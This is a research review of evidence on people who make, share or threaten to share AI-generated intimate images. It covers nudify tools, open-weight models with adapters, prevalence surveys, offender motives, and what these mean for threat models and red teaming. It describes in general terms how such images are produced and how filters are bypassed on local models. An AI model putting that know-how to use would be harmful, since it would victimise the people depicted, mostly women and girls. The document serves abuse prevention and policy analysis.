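# What research on perpetrators implies for threat models of generative image misuse

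## Threat models, intimate image abuse and the tools involved

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images of a real person that someone makes, shares or threatens to share without that person's consent. It is called synthetic NCII when the maker has fabricated or altered the image with AI or other digital tools. Synthetic NCII came to wide notice in December 2017, when Reddit users made nude pictures of celebrities with a face-swapping model. In December 2025, X users used Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, to produce thousands of sexualised images of real people. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) compares the two episodes. Over those eight years, the tools grew from small models made by independent programmers to large systems owned by major AI companies, while the targets remained disproportionately women and girls.

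A threat model is a stated set of assumptions about the person a safeguard should stop. Much of the research on people who make and share non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) describes a person with an easy-to-use tool and a photograph of someone they know, whereas security practitioners tend to assume a skilled attacker who defeats safeguards.

### The abuse and its separate acts

Image-based sexual abuse is the wider category, and covers taking, creating, sharing or threatening to share intimate images without consent, whether the images are real or synthetic. Matlach, Oehmig and von Bredow (2026) note in *Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) Abuse* that many writers use the term interchangeably with NCII. They define consent as specific to a purpose, so a picture taken with the subject's agreement becomes NCII when a former partner later posts it. They also object to the older label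 "revenge porn", partly because it presumes a motive. Ding and colleagues report a similar objection from activists to "deepfake pornography", since "pornography" suggests that the person shown agreed.

A threat model of NCII needs to distinguish four acts, because different measures work against each. Someone can create an image in private, and it may never leave their phone. Sharing means passing the image to anyone else, whether one friend or the whole internet. Threatening requires neither, since a person can threaten someone with an image that does not exist yet. Viewing means looking at images others have made. For the threat model, an offender is anyone who creates, shares or threatens, whether or not prosecutors ever charge them.

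The law often treats these acts differently. Matlach and colleagues point out that a 2024 European Union directive obliges member states to criminalise sharing NCII by 2027 but not creating it, whereas the United Kingdom has moved to criminalise requesting and creating it as well. In the United States, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act prohibits non-consensual distribution and gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a report. Ding and colleagues read 63 laws from 44 states and found that the great majority targeted individuals who create, solicit or spread the images, while only five explicitly addressed the companies behind the technology.

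### Three kinds of tool

A general-purpose hosted generator is an ordinary image product or chatbot that runs on its operator's servers. People use it for advertisements, illustrations and holiday cards, and a few use it for NCII. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) note in *Deepfakes on Demand* that every request passes through a channel the developer controls. The developer can therefore refuse a request, filter the output, keep a log or ban the account. Developers don't always use these controls well. On 9 January 2026, after the Grok episode, X restricted the chatbot's image function to paying subscribers, but journalists soon found that free users could still reach the same model through other interfaces. Ding and colleagues conclude that one model can have several interfaces, and that closing one leaves the rest open.

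A nudify tool has one function, which is to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude or sexual image of that person. This is close to the definition in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024). The tools are usually websites or bots inside messaging apps, and users pay with credits, according to *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026). The user needs one picture and a few minutes. Most nudify tools are hosted, so their operators could refuse requests as mainstream developers can, but they don't want to because fulfilling those requests is their business. Refusal has to come from the companies they depend on, such as app stores, web hosts and payment processors.

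The third kind is an open-weight model with an adapter. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter outside the developer's control. An adapter is a small add-on file that tunes such a model to a particular person or subject. Most adapters use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which adds small matrices of numbers to the model's layers and trains only those, leaving the original weights unchanged. Because so few numbers are trained, the process needs little computing. Hawkins and colleagues report that about twenty images and fifteen minutes on a consumer-grade computer can be enough. Someone still has to assemble the images and get the software running, or find someone who already has.

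Once a model is running on a private computer, no provider can refuse the user's requests. Hawkins and colleagues explain that filters often fail in this setting because the user can run the model without them. The developer's chance to prevent misuse comes before release, when it decides what to train on and whether to publish the weights. A site that hosts adapters can delete them, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

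These kinds of tools differ more in who controls them than in their technology. A nudify tool may well run on an open-weight model, but its operators seldom disclose which one, and Ding and colleagues know of no study that has traced such tools to their underlying models.

### What a threat model contains

In *Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence* (2021), Slupska and Tanczer brought threat modeling from computer security into research on domestic abuse. They describe a threat model as a systematic analysis of a probable attacker's profile, the likely routes of attack and what the attacker most wants. They concede that practitioners use the term in "dissimilar and perhaps incompatible ways". They work with four questions from the security engineer Adam Shostack: what are you building, what can go wrong with it, what should you do about that, and did you do a decent job?

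The nearest equivalent in AI policy is the "threat profile" in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers. A profile identifies the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, the model's contribution to each task, and the harm itself. The draft adds that misuse risk depends partly on the motivations, resources and constraints of the people involved, so a developer cannot assess it from the model alone.

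Dividing the offender profile into seven parts helps in modeling threats of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). One hypothetical offender is a university student who has seen a classmate's profile photo.

| Part | What it records | The student |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who misuses the system | A man of twenty, in the same seminar as the target |
| Goal | What he wants | A fake nude of her to show two friends |
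| Skill | What he can do unaided | Upload a photo and type a request; he has never run a model on his own computer |
| Access to the target | What closeness gives him | Her photo, her name, and a group chat of people who would recognise her |
| Resources | Time, money and equipment | A phone, a free evening and a little spending money |
| Persistence | How long he goes on after a setback | One or two tries |
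| Constraints | What might stop him | A refusal, a fee, or the thought that she or the university will find out |

Every entry in the last column is a guess until someone gathers evidence for it, and the entries affect one another. A former boyfriend who wants to humiliate the same woman has more photographs of her than the student does, and he knows exactly which relatives and colleagues to send the result to. He may also be willing to spend weeks on it. A refusal that makes the student give up might only lead the former boyfriend to look for another tool, even if the two men have the same technical skill.

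### The skilled attacker

Neither man resembles the attacker that security specialists usually have in mind. Slupska and Tanczer describe the field as concentrating on remote outsiders who exploit flaws in hardware or software. For an image generator, the equivalent is a person who methodically tries to get past the filters, or who downloads a model and removes them.

Guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute on testing AI models similarly advises developers to hire red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, and to choose them for their ability to succeed. The team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. If real attackers might still be better equipped, the developer should consider giving the team more resources or making its task easier.

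This makes sense where one success could kill many people, as with a biological weapon, because the developer needs to know the most that anyone could achieve. The reasoning holds for images up to a point, because if a capable team fails to get NCII out of a product, the student will presumably fail too. But if the team succeeds after two days, the developer has learned very little about whether the product would refuse the student or give him the picture if he typed one plain sentence.

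The draft leaves room for a profile of someone like him. It includes NCII among the harms it covers, and it calls for developers to base their profiles on real data and case studies and to consider how many malicious actors there may be. However, its worked appendices deal with chemical and biological misuse and cyberattacks.

### The correction from research on partner abuse

Researchers who study intimate partner violence found this mismatch years before image generators worked well. For *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues worked with New York City's centres for victims of domestic violence. They held 11 focus groups with 39 survivors and interviewed 50 professionals, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. Participants often described abusers as hackers, but the methods they recounted were mostly mundane. Abusers guessed passwords or demanded them,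 read the bills for family phone plans they paid for, and tracked their partners with a feature meant for finding lost phones. Fifteen participants suspected spyware, but the researchers heard of only three confirmed cases.

Freed and colleagues drew the idea of the "UI-bound adversary" (UI stands for user interface) from this material. Such a person logs in like a legitimate user, often with the victim's own password, and does only what the ordinary screens and buttons allow, without exploiting software flaws to gain extra privileges. Conventional defences are poor at stopping him because they are designed to keep out strangers, and he already knows the victim's password, first pet's name and daily routine. Where abusers did use more advanced technology, they could buy or download it ready-made, a trend the researchers called the commoditisation of abuse tools. Nudify tools fit that description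 closely.

At least 25 of the 89 participants had experience with non-consensual intimate images, which made these the most common threat of exposure in the study. In some cases, the abuser used images of other people and described them as the victim, a crude forerunner of synthetic intimate images.

The study is a limited guide to offenders. The survivors were all women, most had left the relationship, and all had reached a support centre, which probably skews the sample towards severe and lasting abuse. No abusers took part. The study's figures count how many participants mentioned something and can't be converted into rates for the population.

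Slupska and Tanczer built a threat model around a controlling partner. Their example is a hypothetical smart lock that residents open with a phone app. The "Owner" of the account can see who came and went and can remove other users, so a controlling partner can lock someone out or track her movements with the product's own features, without a technical attack. One remedy they propose is to require all users to approve fundamental changes to the settings. They call the model a first attempt, based on qualitative studies and one imagined device. The gap they were addressing is well documented, however. An earlier review by Slupska covered 40 papers on smart-home security and found only one that explicitly considered partner violence, and that paper dismissed the risk.

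Other researchers fault the method itself. *Threat Me Right* (2025) argues that standard threat-modelling tools look for dangers to the system, whereas an abuser may harm a person by using the system exactly as its makers intended. According to Rosanna Bellini, designers of defences against phishing and fraud have mostly had in mind adversaries who want money, which can leave out an abusive partner who wants control.

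The idea needs some adjustment to fit image generators. Freed's abuser gets into an account or device that the victim uses. The student logs in as himself, to a product that has no connection to his classmate, and his closeness to the classmate gives him a photograph and an audience rather than a password. Both are interface-bound offenders, meaning that they use only what a product's normal interface offers, with no technical attack. The term describes conduct, so a professional programmer who uploads a colleague's photo to a nudify tool is interface-bound too. So is someone who rewords a refused request, although at some point persistent rewording shades into the work of a skilled attacker.

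### The question for design

If the typical offender is unskilled, known to the target and only mildly motivated, that could change how developers test their models for misuse, whether they release the weights, and how platforms remove images.

Medeiros and colleagues found that users vary in technical skill, with sophisticated users gathering on one forum and less skilled ones on another. Matlach and colleagues report that identified perpetrators are typically partners, friends, relatives or acquaintances of the victim. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, found that non-celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets in their study of the forum 4chan. They take this as a sign that users increasingly target people in their own circles, but it is weaker evidence of a personal connection than Matlach and colleagues' finding, since a non-celebrity can also be a stranger to the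 user.

The strength of perpetrators' motivation is the least settled part of the threat model. Slupska and Tanczer describe perpetrators of technology-facilitated abuse as often "highly motivated or even obsessed", but their evidence comes from abusive relationships and may say little about a student showing off to friends. A refusal or a small fee could prevent a good deal of abuse if most offenders resemble that student, but would mainly delay it if most resemble an obsessed former boyfriend.

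## How many people do this, and who they are

Estimates of the proportion of people who have made, shared or threatened to share synthetic NCII range from under 2% to about 12%. They differ mostly because researchers surveyed different groups and counted different things. Nearly all the figures come from online panels, whose members have signed up with a market research company to fill in questionnaires for a small payment.

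### The surveys

The largest survey, reported by Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, covered 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023. The polling firm YouGov selected them to match each country's population by age, gender and region. Respondents were asked what they had done since they turned 18. Those who admitted an offence with a digitally altered image were then asked whether it was a video and, if so, whether the video was a deepfake. Only those who said yes to both questions counted as offenders, and they made up 1.8% of adults. Of all adults surveyed, 1.0% had made such a video, 1.0% had threatened to share one and 0.7% had shared one, with some having done more than one of these. National rates ranged from 0.3% in Belgium to 2.6% in the United States.

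The same respondents also answered questions about real images. Umbach and Henry (2025) used those answers to measure image-based sexual abuse of every kind, and found that more than one in ten adults had committed it. Most of these offenders had committed more than one form. Henry (2024), in *Sextortion*, measured only threats and found that 4.8% had threatened to share someone's intimate images. Deepfake videos were therefore a small part of image-based sexual abuse in 2023.

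*Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a later survey by Umbach, Henry and other colleagues, who used a different panel company to survey 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, about 2,400 in each. One question asked respondents how many times since turning 18 they had "posted, sent, or shown a fake or digitally altered nude/sexual ..." of another adult without permission. Overall, 3.2% had made, shared or threatened to share such an image using AI. The rate was 6.1% in the United Kingdom, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the United States. A further 1.4% had done the same with images altered by other means, 0.5% were unsure whether AI was involved, and 0.3% had threatened someone with an altered image that did not exist.

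Viewing was far more common, at 18%. Public forums show a similar imbalance. Han and colleagues, cited in Döring and Le (2026), analyzed about 42,000 videos and 611,000 user profiles from one large marketplace for sexual deepfakes, or about fourteen profiles per video.

An older survey of 6,109 people, by Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2022), found a higher rate. About 8% had made, shared or threatened to share a digitally altered intimate image, whether or not it was made with AI.

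Two surveys of young people produced different rates. For *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), the child-protection organisation Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in September and October 2024, and 2% said they had used technology to make a deepfake nude of someone else. That is 24 people, and Thorn treats its findings about them as only a rough indication. *AI altered explicit imagery abuse* (G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido, 2026) reports much higher rates from a Spanish survey of 1,210 people aged 16 to 29, conducted in June and July 2024. In that survey, 11.8% said they had used "AI or similar" to create fake intimate or sexual content of people close to them, such as relatives, friends, colleagues or classmates, and 12.6% said they had shared such content.

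| Survey | Respondents | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues, 2024 | 16,693 adults, ten countries | Deepfake videos, since age 18 | 1.8% |
| Umbach and Henry, 2025 | The same people | Any image-based sexual abuse | Over 10% |
| Umbach and colleagues, 2026, as Hedrih reports | 7,231 adults, three countries | Photos or videos involving AI, since age 18 | 3.2% |
| Flynn and colleagues, 2022 | 6,109 people | Any digitally altered image | About 8% |
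| Thorn, 2025 | 1,200 Americans aged 13–20 | Making a deepfake nude, ever | 2% |
| G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido, 2026 | 1,210 Spaniards aged 16–29 | Fakes of people close to them, ever | 11.8% made, 12.6% shared |

### Why the figures differ

The definition affects the estimates most, as victims' answers in the ten-country survey show. When asked about deepfake videos, 1.2% of respondents said that someone had made one depicting them. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) counted any image in which someone had digitally altered a respondent's face or body to make them look nude or sexual, and reported 8.0%. The wider definition gave a figure almost seven times as high for the same people answering the same questionnaire.

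The offender rate presumably rises too if still pictures are included. Nudify tools mostly produce stills, so the 1.8% probably misses much of what people do with them. The 8% that Flynn and colleagues found also looks less surprising, since it includes people who pasted faces onto bodies with ordinary editing software. In the three-country survey, adding the offenders who used no AI, those who were unsure and those who made empty threats brings the total to at most 5.4%.

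Age explains part of the gap between the surveys. In Spain, 0.8% of adults counted as offenders in the ten-country survey, against 11.8% of young people a year later. People aged 18 to 29 make up roughly a sixth of Spain's adults, so even if every Spanish offender in 2023 had belonged to that group, the rate within it would have been about 5%. The rest of the difference must come from still images, the spread of easier tools during that year, or the way the Spanish questionnaire presented its answer options.

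A trend over time is harder to see. The American rate was 2.6% in both surveys by Umbach's group, although the later one also counted photographs, which might have raised it. The Australian rate went from 2.4% to 3.5%, which could be chance. The panels also differed, so neither comparison is strong evidence about growth.

One number looks wrong at first. The simple average of the British, Australian and American rates is 4.1%, yet the overall rate is 3.2%. The likely reason is weighting by population, which Umbach and Henry had used when they pooled countries in the earlier survey. The United States has roughly 265 million adults, the United Kingdom 55 million and Australia 21 million. In millions of adults, the calculation is:

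(265 × 2.6% + 55 × 6.1% + 21 × 3.5%) ÷ 341 = 3.2%

This matches the published figure, so the headline rate mostly reflects the American respondents. The British rate is nearly twice as high. Sampling error cannot explain the difference, because with 2,400 respondents it would move the British figure by only about one percentage point in either direction. Britons may actually do this more often, or the British panel may have answered differently.

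### Age and gender

In the three-country survey, younger adults were more likely to offend than older ones. The Spanish data suggest that the peak comes after people leave school. About 6% of those aged 16 to 19 had made a fake, compared with 15% of those aged 20 to 24 and 14% of those aged 25 to 29. G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido had expected the youngest group to have the highest rate. The question covered respondents' whole lives, so older people had had more years to make one, but this probably explains little of the gap because easy AI tools were so new in 2024.

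Surveys of adults cannot show how much of the offending happens at school. Both surveys by Umbach's group included only adults and left out anything respondents did before they turned 18. In South Korea, 3.1% of adults said they had been victims of deepfake pornography and 1.2% admitted an offence, the widest gap in percentage points among the ten countries. Offenders under 18 could explain this gap, but so could adults who did not admit offending. Criminal statistics can also miss children below the age of criminal responsibility. G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido describe a series of Spanish cases, mostly of boys targeting girls, in which some of those responsible were under 14, the age at which criminal responsibility begins in Spain.

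Surveys produce higher figures when they ask young people about others than when they ask them about themselves. In Thorn's survey, 12% personally knew someone who, while under 18, had made or reshared a deepfake nude of a minor. This is consistent with 2% of young people making them, since a year group of 100 pupils would then include two creators, and many of the others might know about them. Acquaintance figures help show how many schools the problem reaches, but they can't replace a count of offenders.

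More recent youth surveys mostly measure victimisation. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17 in November and December 2025. Some 3% admitted resharing another person's nudes without consent, but that figure does not separate synthetic images from real ones. In Australia, the Australian Cybercrime Observatory surveyed 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 in early 2026. ICMEC Australia's *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking* reports that AI featured in more than a quarter of cases of image-based child sexual abuse. Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), a notice by an Australian member of parliament, adds that at least one in 25 had experienced victimisation involving AI before turning 18, or had a close friend who had. Neither figure includes the offenders' ages.

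Men offend more often than women, but the gap is smaller than one might expect. In the ten-country survey, 1.5% of men and 0.6% of women had made a deepfake video, and the same percentages had made threats. For sharing, the difference was too small to rule out chance. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, women account for nearly three in ten of those who admitted making a video. In Spain, 14% of men and 10% of women had made a fake, which puts women's share at about 40%.

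Victims also report mostly male offenders. Umbach and colleagues asked victims of any image-based sexual abuse about their most significant experience, and 56.6% said the offender was a man, while 30.5% said a woman. Döring and Le report a stronger pattern on social media, where people who post about making these images are mainly men, and victims and bystanders are mainly women. However, people choose whether to post, so social media gives a poor estimate of the share of women among those who make images but don't post about it.

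Other characteristics predict little. In the three-country survey, people with disabilities and non-white respondents had higher rates of offending, although the racial difference in Britain disappeared after adjustment for other factors. In Spain, people with more education offended less, and those who were not heterosexual offended more. But all the traits in the Spanish statistical model together explained only about 6% of the variation in who made fakes, on a standard measure of fit, so a developer could not pick out likely offenders from customers' demographic details.

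### Whom they target

According to Hedrih, offenders in the three-country survey most often targeted current or former sexual partners. In the ten-country survey, most victims knew the offender, and almost half named a current or former partner. Women named a current partner more often than men did (23.6% against 15.2%) and a colleague less often (1.5% against 4.4%).

The victims' answers cover all image-based sexual abuse, so they may overstate how often partners are responsible for synthetic images. Someone who shares a real intimate picture has often received it from the person in it, which makes partners more likely perpetrators. A fake requires only an ordinary photograph, so classmates and colleagues may make up a larger share of perpetrators in synthetic cases. Victims also described the experience that had affected them most, and betrayal by a partner may be easier to remember than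 a fake made by someone they hardly knew. The Spanish survey shows that people readily target their own circle, but it can't resolve this question because its questions covered only people close to the respondent.

Surprisingly, more sharers of synthetic images in the three-country survey said they had shared images of men (56%) than of women (41%). These figures are imprecise because only some of the roughly 230 offenders had shared images. If 100 had, each figure could be off by about ten points in either direction. Other surveys also suggest that men are targeted more than women. In the ten-country survey, 9.4% of men and 6.6% of women said someone had made a digitally altered intimate image of them.

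Online collections look very different from survey results. Umbach and colleagues cite an estimate that sexualised images of women actors and musicians account for 96% of deepfake videos online. They suggest that extortion may explain some of the discrepancy, because it often targets men and the images may never become public. They also suggest that famous women seldom turn up in survey panels. Another difference is that surveys count each person once, however much they post. A man who sends one fake of a friend to a group chat counts the same as someone who posts hundreds of videos of actresses, but a study of a public forum would miss the first man entirely and find mostly the second person's videos.

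Of the 24 creators in Thorn's survey of young people, 74% had made images of females, but boys in their early teens reported being targets as often as young adult women did (10% each). South Korea was the only one of the ten countries where significantly more women than men reported image-based sexual abuse (24.0% against 13.6%). A safeguard that checks only for images of women would therefore miss many targets. Even where men and women are victims equally often, the harm may not be equal. Among people who had experienced any image-based sexual abuse, women were about 1.7 times as likely as men to report damage to their mental health.

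### False answers and silence

When few people have done something, a small share of wrong answers can distort the result. If 1% of the 7,231 respondents in the three-country survey ticked yes by mistake, from boredom or as a joke, that would be about 72 people. A rate of 3.2% corresponds to roughly 230 apparent offenders, so nearly a third of them would not have done it. The unweighted count was probably closer to 290, because weighting reduces the influence of the British responses, and in that case the false answers would make up a quarter.

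The same error would be worse in the ten-country survey, where it would produce 167 of about 300 apparent offenders. But the Belgian result suggests that the real error was smaller. Only 0.3% of Belgian respondents were counted as offenders, so at most 0.3% can have been counted by mistake. To be counted by mistake, a careless respondent would have had to give the wrong answer several times in a row. Careless answers could more easily affect the Spanish result, because the questionnaire offered three options and the first was "I have done it sometime". If 6% of respondents had chosen at random, they would have contributed about two of the 11.8 percentage points.

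False answers also distort the picture of who offends. If half a percentage point of each sex's rate in the ten-country survey were error, the true rates for making a deepfake video would be 1.0% for men and 0.1% for women, and the women's share would fall from nearly three in ten to about one in eleven. False answers can also inflate small groups, because a person who clicks at random is more likely to choose a rare category than a truthful respondent is. In South Korea, 15% of the sample identified as bisexual, compared with 3% to 7% elsewhere. Umbach and colleagues suggest that the people who chose to take part may have been unrepresentative, but careless answers could produce the same result.

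Offenders also have good reasons to lie or stay away. Respondents learned the topic at the start and could leave, and anyone who stayed could choose "prefer not to say". The researchers also left out people who were unsure whether their video was a deepfake. Comparing victims' and offenders' reports of threats gives a rough check for underreporting, because victims know when they have been threatened. In the ten-country survey, 14.5% said that someone had threatened to share their intimate images, while 4.8% admitted making such a threat, or about three victims for every admitted offender. Denial probably explains part of this gap, but not necessarily all of it, because some offenders threaten several people and some extortionists work from countries outside the survey.

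About a quarter of the creators Thorn surveyed said they had never shown the image to anyone, so their targets may never find out. Victim surveys miss these cases and can't be used to check offender surveys, which depend on honest answers from people who have not been caught.

Among adults, false answers inflate the measured rate and silence lowers it, but neither seems large enough to change the order of magnitude. The American rate of 2.6% would mean that almost 7 million adults have done this since turning 18, and subtracting a full percentage point for false answers would still leave about 4 million. A one-point difference between two countries or groups, however, is too unreliable to base a safeguard on.

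## Why people make and share these images

In the three-country survey by Umbach's group, as reported by Hedrih, people who admitted to making synthetic NCII most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off. People who shared it most often said they did it for fun. Victims, and professionals who deal with offenders, talk much more about extortion, humiliation and control. These accounts differ partly because each research method reaches different offenders, and partly because offenders describe their own conduct favorably.

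### Interviews with offenders and victims

The most detailed account is an Australian study, *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with ten offenders and fifteen victims by online audio call in June 2024. A recruitment company invited people on its database to take part. Of the 33 who said they were eligible, 25 agreed to talk for a small payment. The offenders were aged 22 to 53, and eight were men. Where possible, men spoke to a male interviewer, because the team had found in earlier work that male offenders told other men more.

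All ten offenders had both made and shared images, and one had also threatened to share them. Seven had abused real images as well. They mostly used private messages and chat groups to send the pictures to the victim, the victim's friends and family, or their own friends. One man posted to groups with up to 50 members, and another had the pictures printed on T-shirts. Moderators of public platforms would see little of this. The sample included nobody who had made an image and kept it to himself, although about a quarter of the young creators in Thorn's survey had done that.

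Flynn and colleagues sorted the accounts into four motives: money, curiosity, causing harm and peer reinforcement. Money came up only in the victims' interviews. Four of the fifteen victims described extortion after meeting someone online. One man had a video call with a stranger who urged him to undress. He refused and hung up, and then someone took pictures from his social media account, altered them and demanded payment. He did not pay, and at least one of his friends received a picture.

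Only offenders mentioned curiosity, understandably, since victims see the image and what happened to it but not someone experimenting with an app. One participant described a "God like buzz" from being able to create such an image. Curiosity was especially common among offenders aged 35 and over, who had grown up without these tools. Other research on young people who share images had found sexual curiosity, but these offenders were curious about how to make the fake. Curiosity was rarely the only motive, and it cannot explain why all ten then shared what they made.

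Both groups described a wish to cause harm, but only when the target was a partner, a former partner or someone who had turned down an advance. One man, whose partner had cheated on him and left, set up fake profiles of his ex-partner on three dating apps and put altered pictures in their private folders. Another man shared images of a former partner, who was also his employee, in workplace chat groups and in a group that included her adult daughter. He said he had known the harm he might do and had felt out of control with anger. A woman whose former partner had done something similar saw it as an extension of his earlier abuse.

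Peer reinforcement, meaning approval from friends, also came up in both groups. One man made pictures and videos of male friends in sexual situations with other men for their stag parties. Another targeted a friend whom the group already teased for seeming gay. A third said his friends were in awe of his skill and asked how he had done it. He contrasted this with passing around real pictures of women he had slept with, which he called a trophy. Images made for stag parties may help explain why more sharers in the three-country survey had shared images of men than of women.

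### Encouragement and excuses

Flynn and colleagues draw on male peer support theory, which the criminologist Walter DeKeseredy proposed in 1988. According to this theory, some men abuse women partly because their friends hold beliefs that encourage it. The friends may give advice, press a man to conform or make abuse seem normal. A man who feels that a partner has challenged his authority may turn to them for support, which can make him more willing to mistreat her. In the Australian interviews, the support was mostly laughter and compliments.

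The theory fits these cases imperfectly because it concerns violence against women, and several of the targets were men. Flynn and colleagues answer that men also gain status by dominating other men they see as weak or feminine. This explanation is convincing for the friend the others teased, but the theory does not cover the two offenders who were women.

A man who expects praise from his friends may still know that most people would disapprove. In 1957, the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza described five "techniques of neutralization", ways to break a rule one broadly accepts without feeling guilty. Flynn and colleagues found examples of all five, though few of the fourth, which is condemning the people who disapprove.

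| Technique | What the offender claims | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | Something else caused it | AI tools made it so easy |
| Denial of injury | It hurt nobody | It was for a laugh |
| Denial of the victim | The target deserved it | He had cheated on the offender |
| Condemning the condemners | The critics are at fault | People who call it abuse are oversensitive |
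| Appeal to higher loyalties | Something else mattered more | He was fitting in with his friends |

Offenders who blame the tools for being easy to use are making an excuse, but the tools are in fact easy to use. One participant had simply searched online, found a website and put the picture in. Flynn and colleagues conclude that easy tools, together with social acceptance and a lack of punishment, have drawn in people who might otherwise not have offended. The evidence for this comes from the offenders, who have an interest in believing it. However, curiosity was a prominent motive, which also supports this conclusion, since few people would learn a difficult technique just to see whether it worked.

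Neutralization only makes sense if offenders accept that the conduct is usually wrong, and several did. One man said fakes made to damage someone's reputation were harmful but obvious jokes were not. *"It's still abuse"* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026) presented hypothetical cases to 7,231 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and explored how judgments varied with the target's identity, the relationship between the two people and the use of the image. If the public judges by context, an offender can more easily persuade himself that his case is an exception.

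Members of a group can together justify making and sharing these images. One participant belonged to an online community in which up to 20 people edited and circulated pictures of a member's former girlfriend, taken from her account on a subscription site. A couple of them objected, but the rest decided that the pictures were "fair game" because she had put the originals online herself.

### How common each motive is

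Ten interviews can show that a motive exists but not how common it is. In the three-country survey, 22% of creators and 26% of sharers said they had wanted to destroy the target's reputation. Financial gain was a motive for 12% of creators and 20% of sharers.

These percentages describe small groups, since the whole survey probably contained fewer than 300 offenders. If 100 people had shared, the margin of error for the 26% would be:

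1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74 ÷ 100) = 0.086, or about 9 percentage points either way

The table applies the same calculation to each figure, for groups of 100 and of 200.

| Motive | Published figure | Range if 100 people answered | Range if 200 people answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators: ruin a reputation | 22% | 14–30% | 16–28% |
| Sharers: ruin a reputation | 26% | 17–35% | 20–32% |
| Creators: money | 12% | 6–18% | 7–17% |
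| Sharers: money | 20% | 12–28% | 14–26% |

The difference between 22% and 26% could be due to chance with groups of either size, so we can't conclude from the survey that sharers are more hostile than creators. Careless answers make the figures less certain still, because they inflate rare motives more than common ones. A substantial minority of offenders, perhaps between a seventh and a third, probably want to ruin someone's reputation.

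None of the offenders interviewed in Australia mentioned money as a motive, but this is consistent with the survey. If 12% of offenders wanted money, there would be a 28% chance (0.88¹⁰) that a random group of ten included none who did. At 20%, the chance would still be about 10%. People who run extortion as a business, perhaps from another country, are also unlikely to join an Australian research panel.

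*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes financial gain as apparently one of the main motives for perpetrators. That may well be true of people who sell images or run websites, but most creators in the survey gave no financial motive.

### What other methods find

*Understanding the attitudes and motivations of adults who engage in image-based abuse* (Mortreux, Kellard and colleagues, 2019) shows that accounts of the offence depend heavily on who gives them. The researchers, working for Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, interviewed 16 adults as offenders, although one had only thought about offending and two had been accused but did not admit it. They also interviewed 12 professionals, including police officers, defence lawyers and psychologists. The cases mainly involved real images.

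The professionals ranked abuse around relationships, often linked to domestic violence, as the most common type, and they attributed it to revenge and a desire for control. Only two of the offenders described abuse of that type. Others had shown friends a nude picture from a dating app or passed on a picture of someone they knew, and said they did it to show off or amuse people. Both accounts can be right, because police and lawyers see the cases serious enough to reach them, while a man who set out to harm his former wife has little reason to answer a recruitment advert.

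Flynn's four motives do not include sexual gratification, which is prominent in Reddit posts about these images. Le and Döring (2026), in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, collected 134 posts about specific cases, 30 of them by offenders, 43 by victims and 61 by bystanders. Half of the posts described the offender as a current or former friend or acquaintance of the victim, and 28% mentioned a stranger. Le and Döring then studied seven threads closely. In five, the offender had acted mainly for sexual gratification, often alongside pornography use that he considered a problem.

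After a romantic rejection, one offender made images of a woman he knew. He wrote that he had neither shared nor kept them, and that his guilt had led him to think of suicide. Commenters gave him sympathy and advice. Another offender made images of his female friends, called the habit addictive and said he no longer watched ordinary pornography. Many of those who replied to him asked which tool he used.

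These posts cannot show how common such offenders are, because Le and Döring did not screen out invented stories and favoured threads with many comments. But the posts describe people missing from the Australian interviews. An offender who keeps his images private has no audience to impress, and he may find a sexual motive harder to admit to an interviewer than to strangers on an anonymous forum.

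In *Doing gender*, Henry, Vowles and Beard (2026) studied 47 websites devoted to sharing non-consensual images and concluded that users share them partly to bond with other men. Treating women as objects becomes a group ritual that earns members standing and holds the group together. The desire to keep that standing could explain persistent posting better than curiosity does. However, researchers who observe a website see only what users do in front of one another, so they will find displays of masculinity more easily than private desires.

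Parton and Rogers (2025) reviewed 60 studies and earlier reviews of image-based sexual abuse from 2015 to 2023, mostly from English-speaking countries. The motives reported in this research include humour, humiliating or controlling a partner, sexual gratification, social status and money, and offenders rarely have only one. Only five of the studies used interviews, and many sampled university students, which may exaggerate the importance of jokes. One study in the review suggests that masculinity and male bonding matter more to older men.

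These studies all agree, but they are less independent than they look. Parton and Rogers include the eSafety report in their review. Asher Flynn and Nicola Henry worked on that report. Flynn later led the Australian interviews, and Henry also worked on the website study and the three-country survey.

### Whether a joke is a motive

Perhaps surveys should not count fun as a motive at all, since "it was for a laugh" appears in the table of excuses. Offenders give their reasons afterwards, when they have their conduct to defend. Flynn and colleagues treat phrases such as "sharing a joke" as euphemisms that play down the abuse. Humour and hostility also go together easily. In the case of the friend whom the others teased for seeming gay, the joke was to humiliate the friend. One victim said her classmate wanted both to get the better of her and to make his friends laugh.

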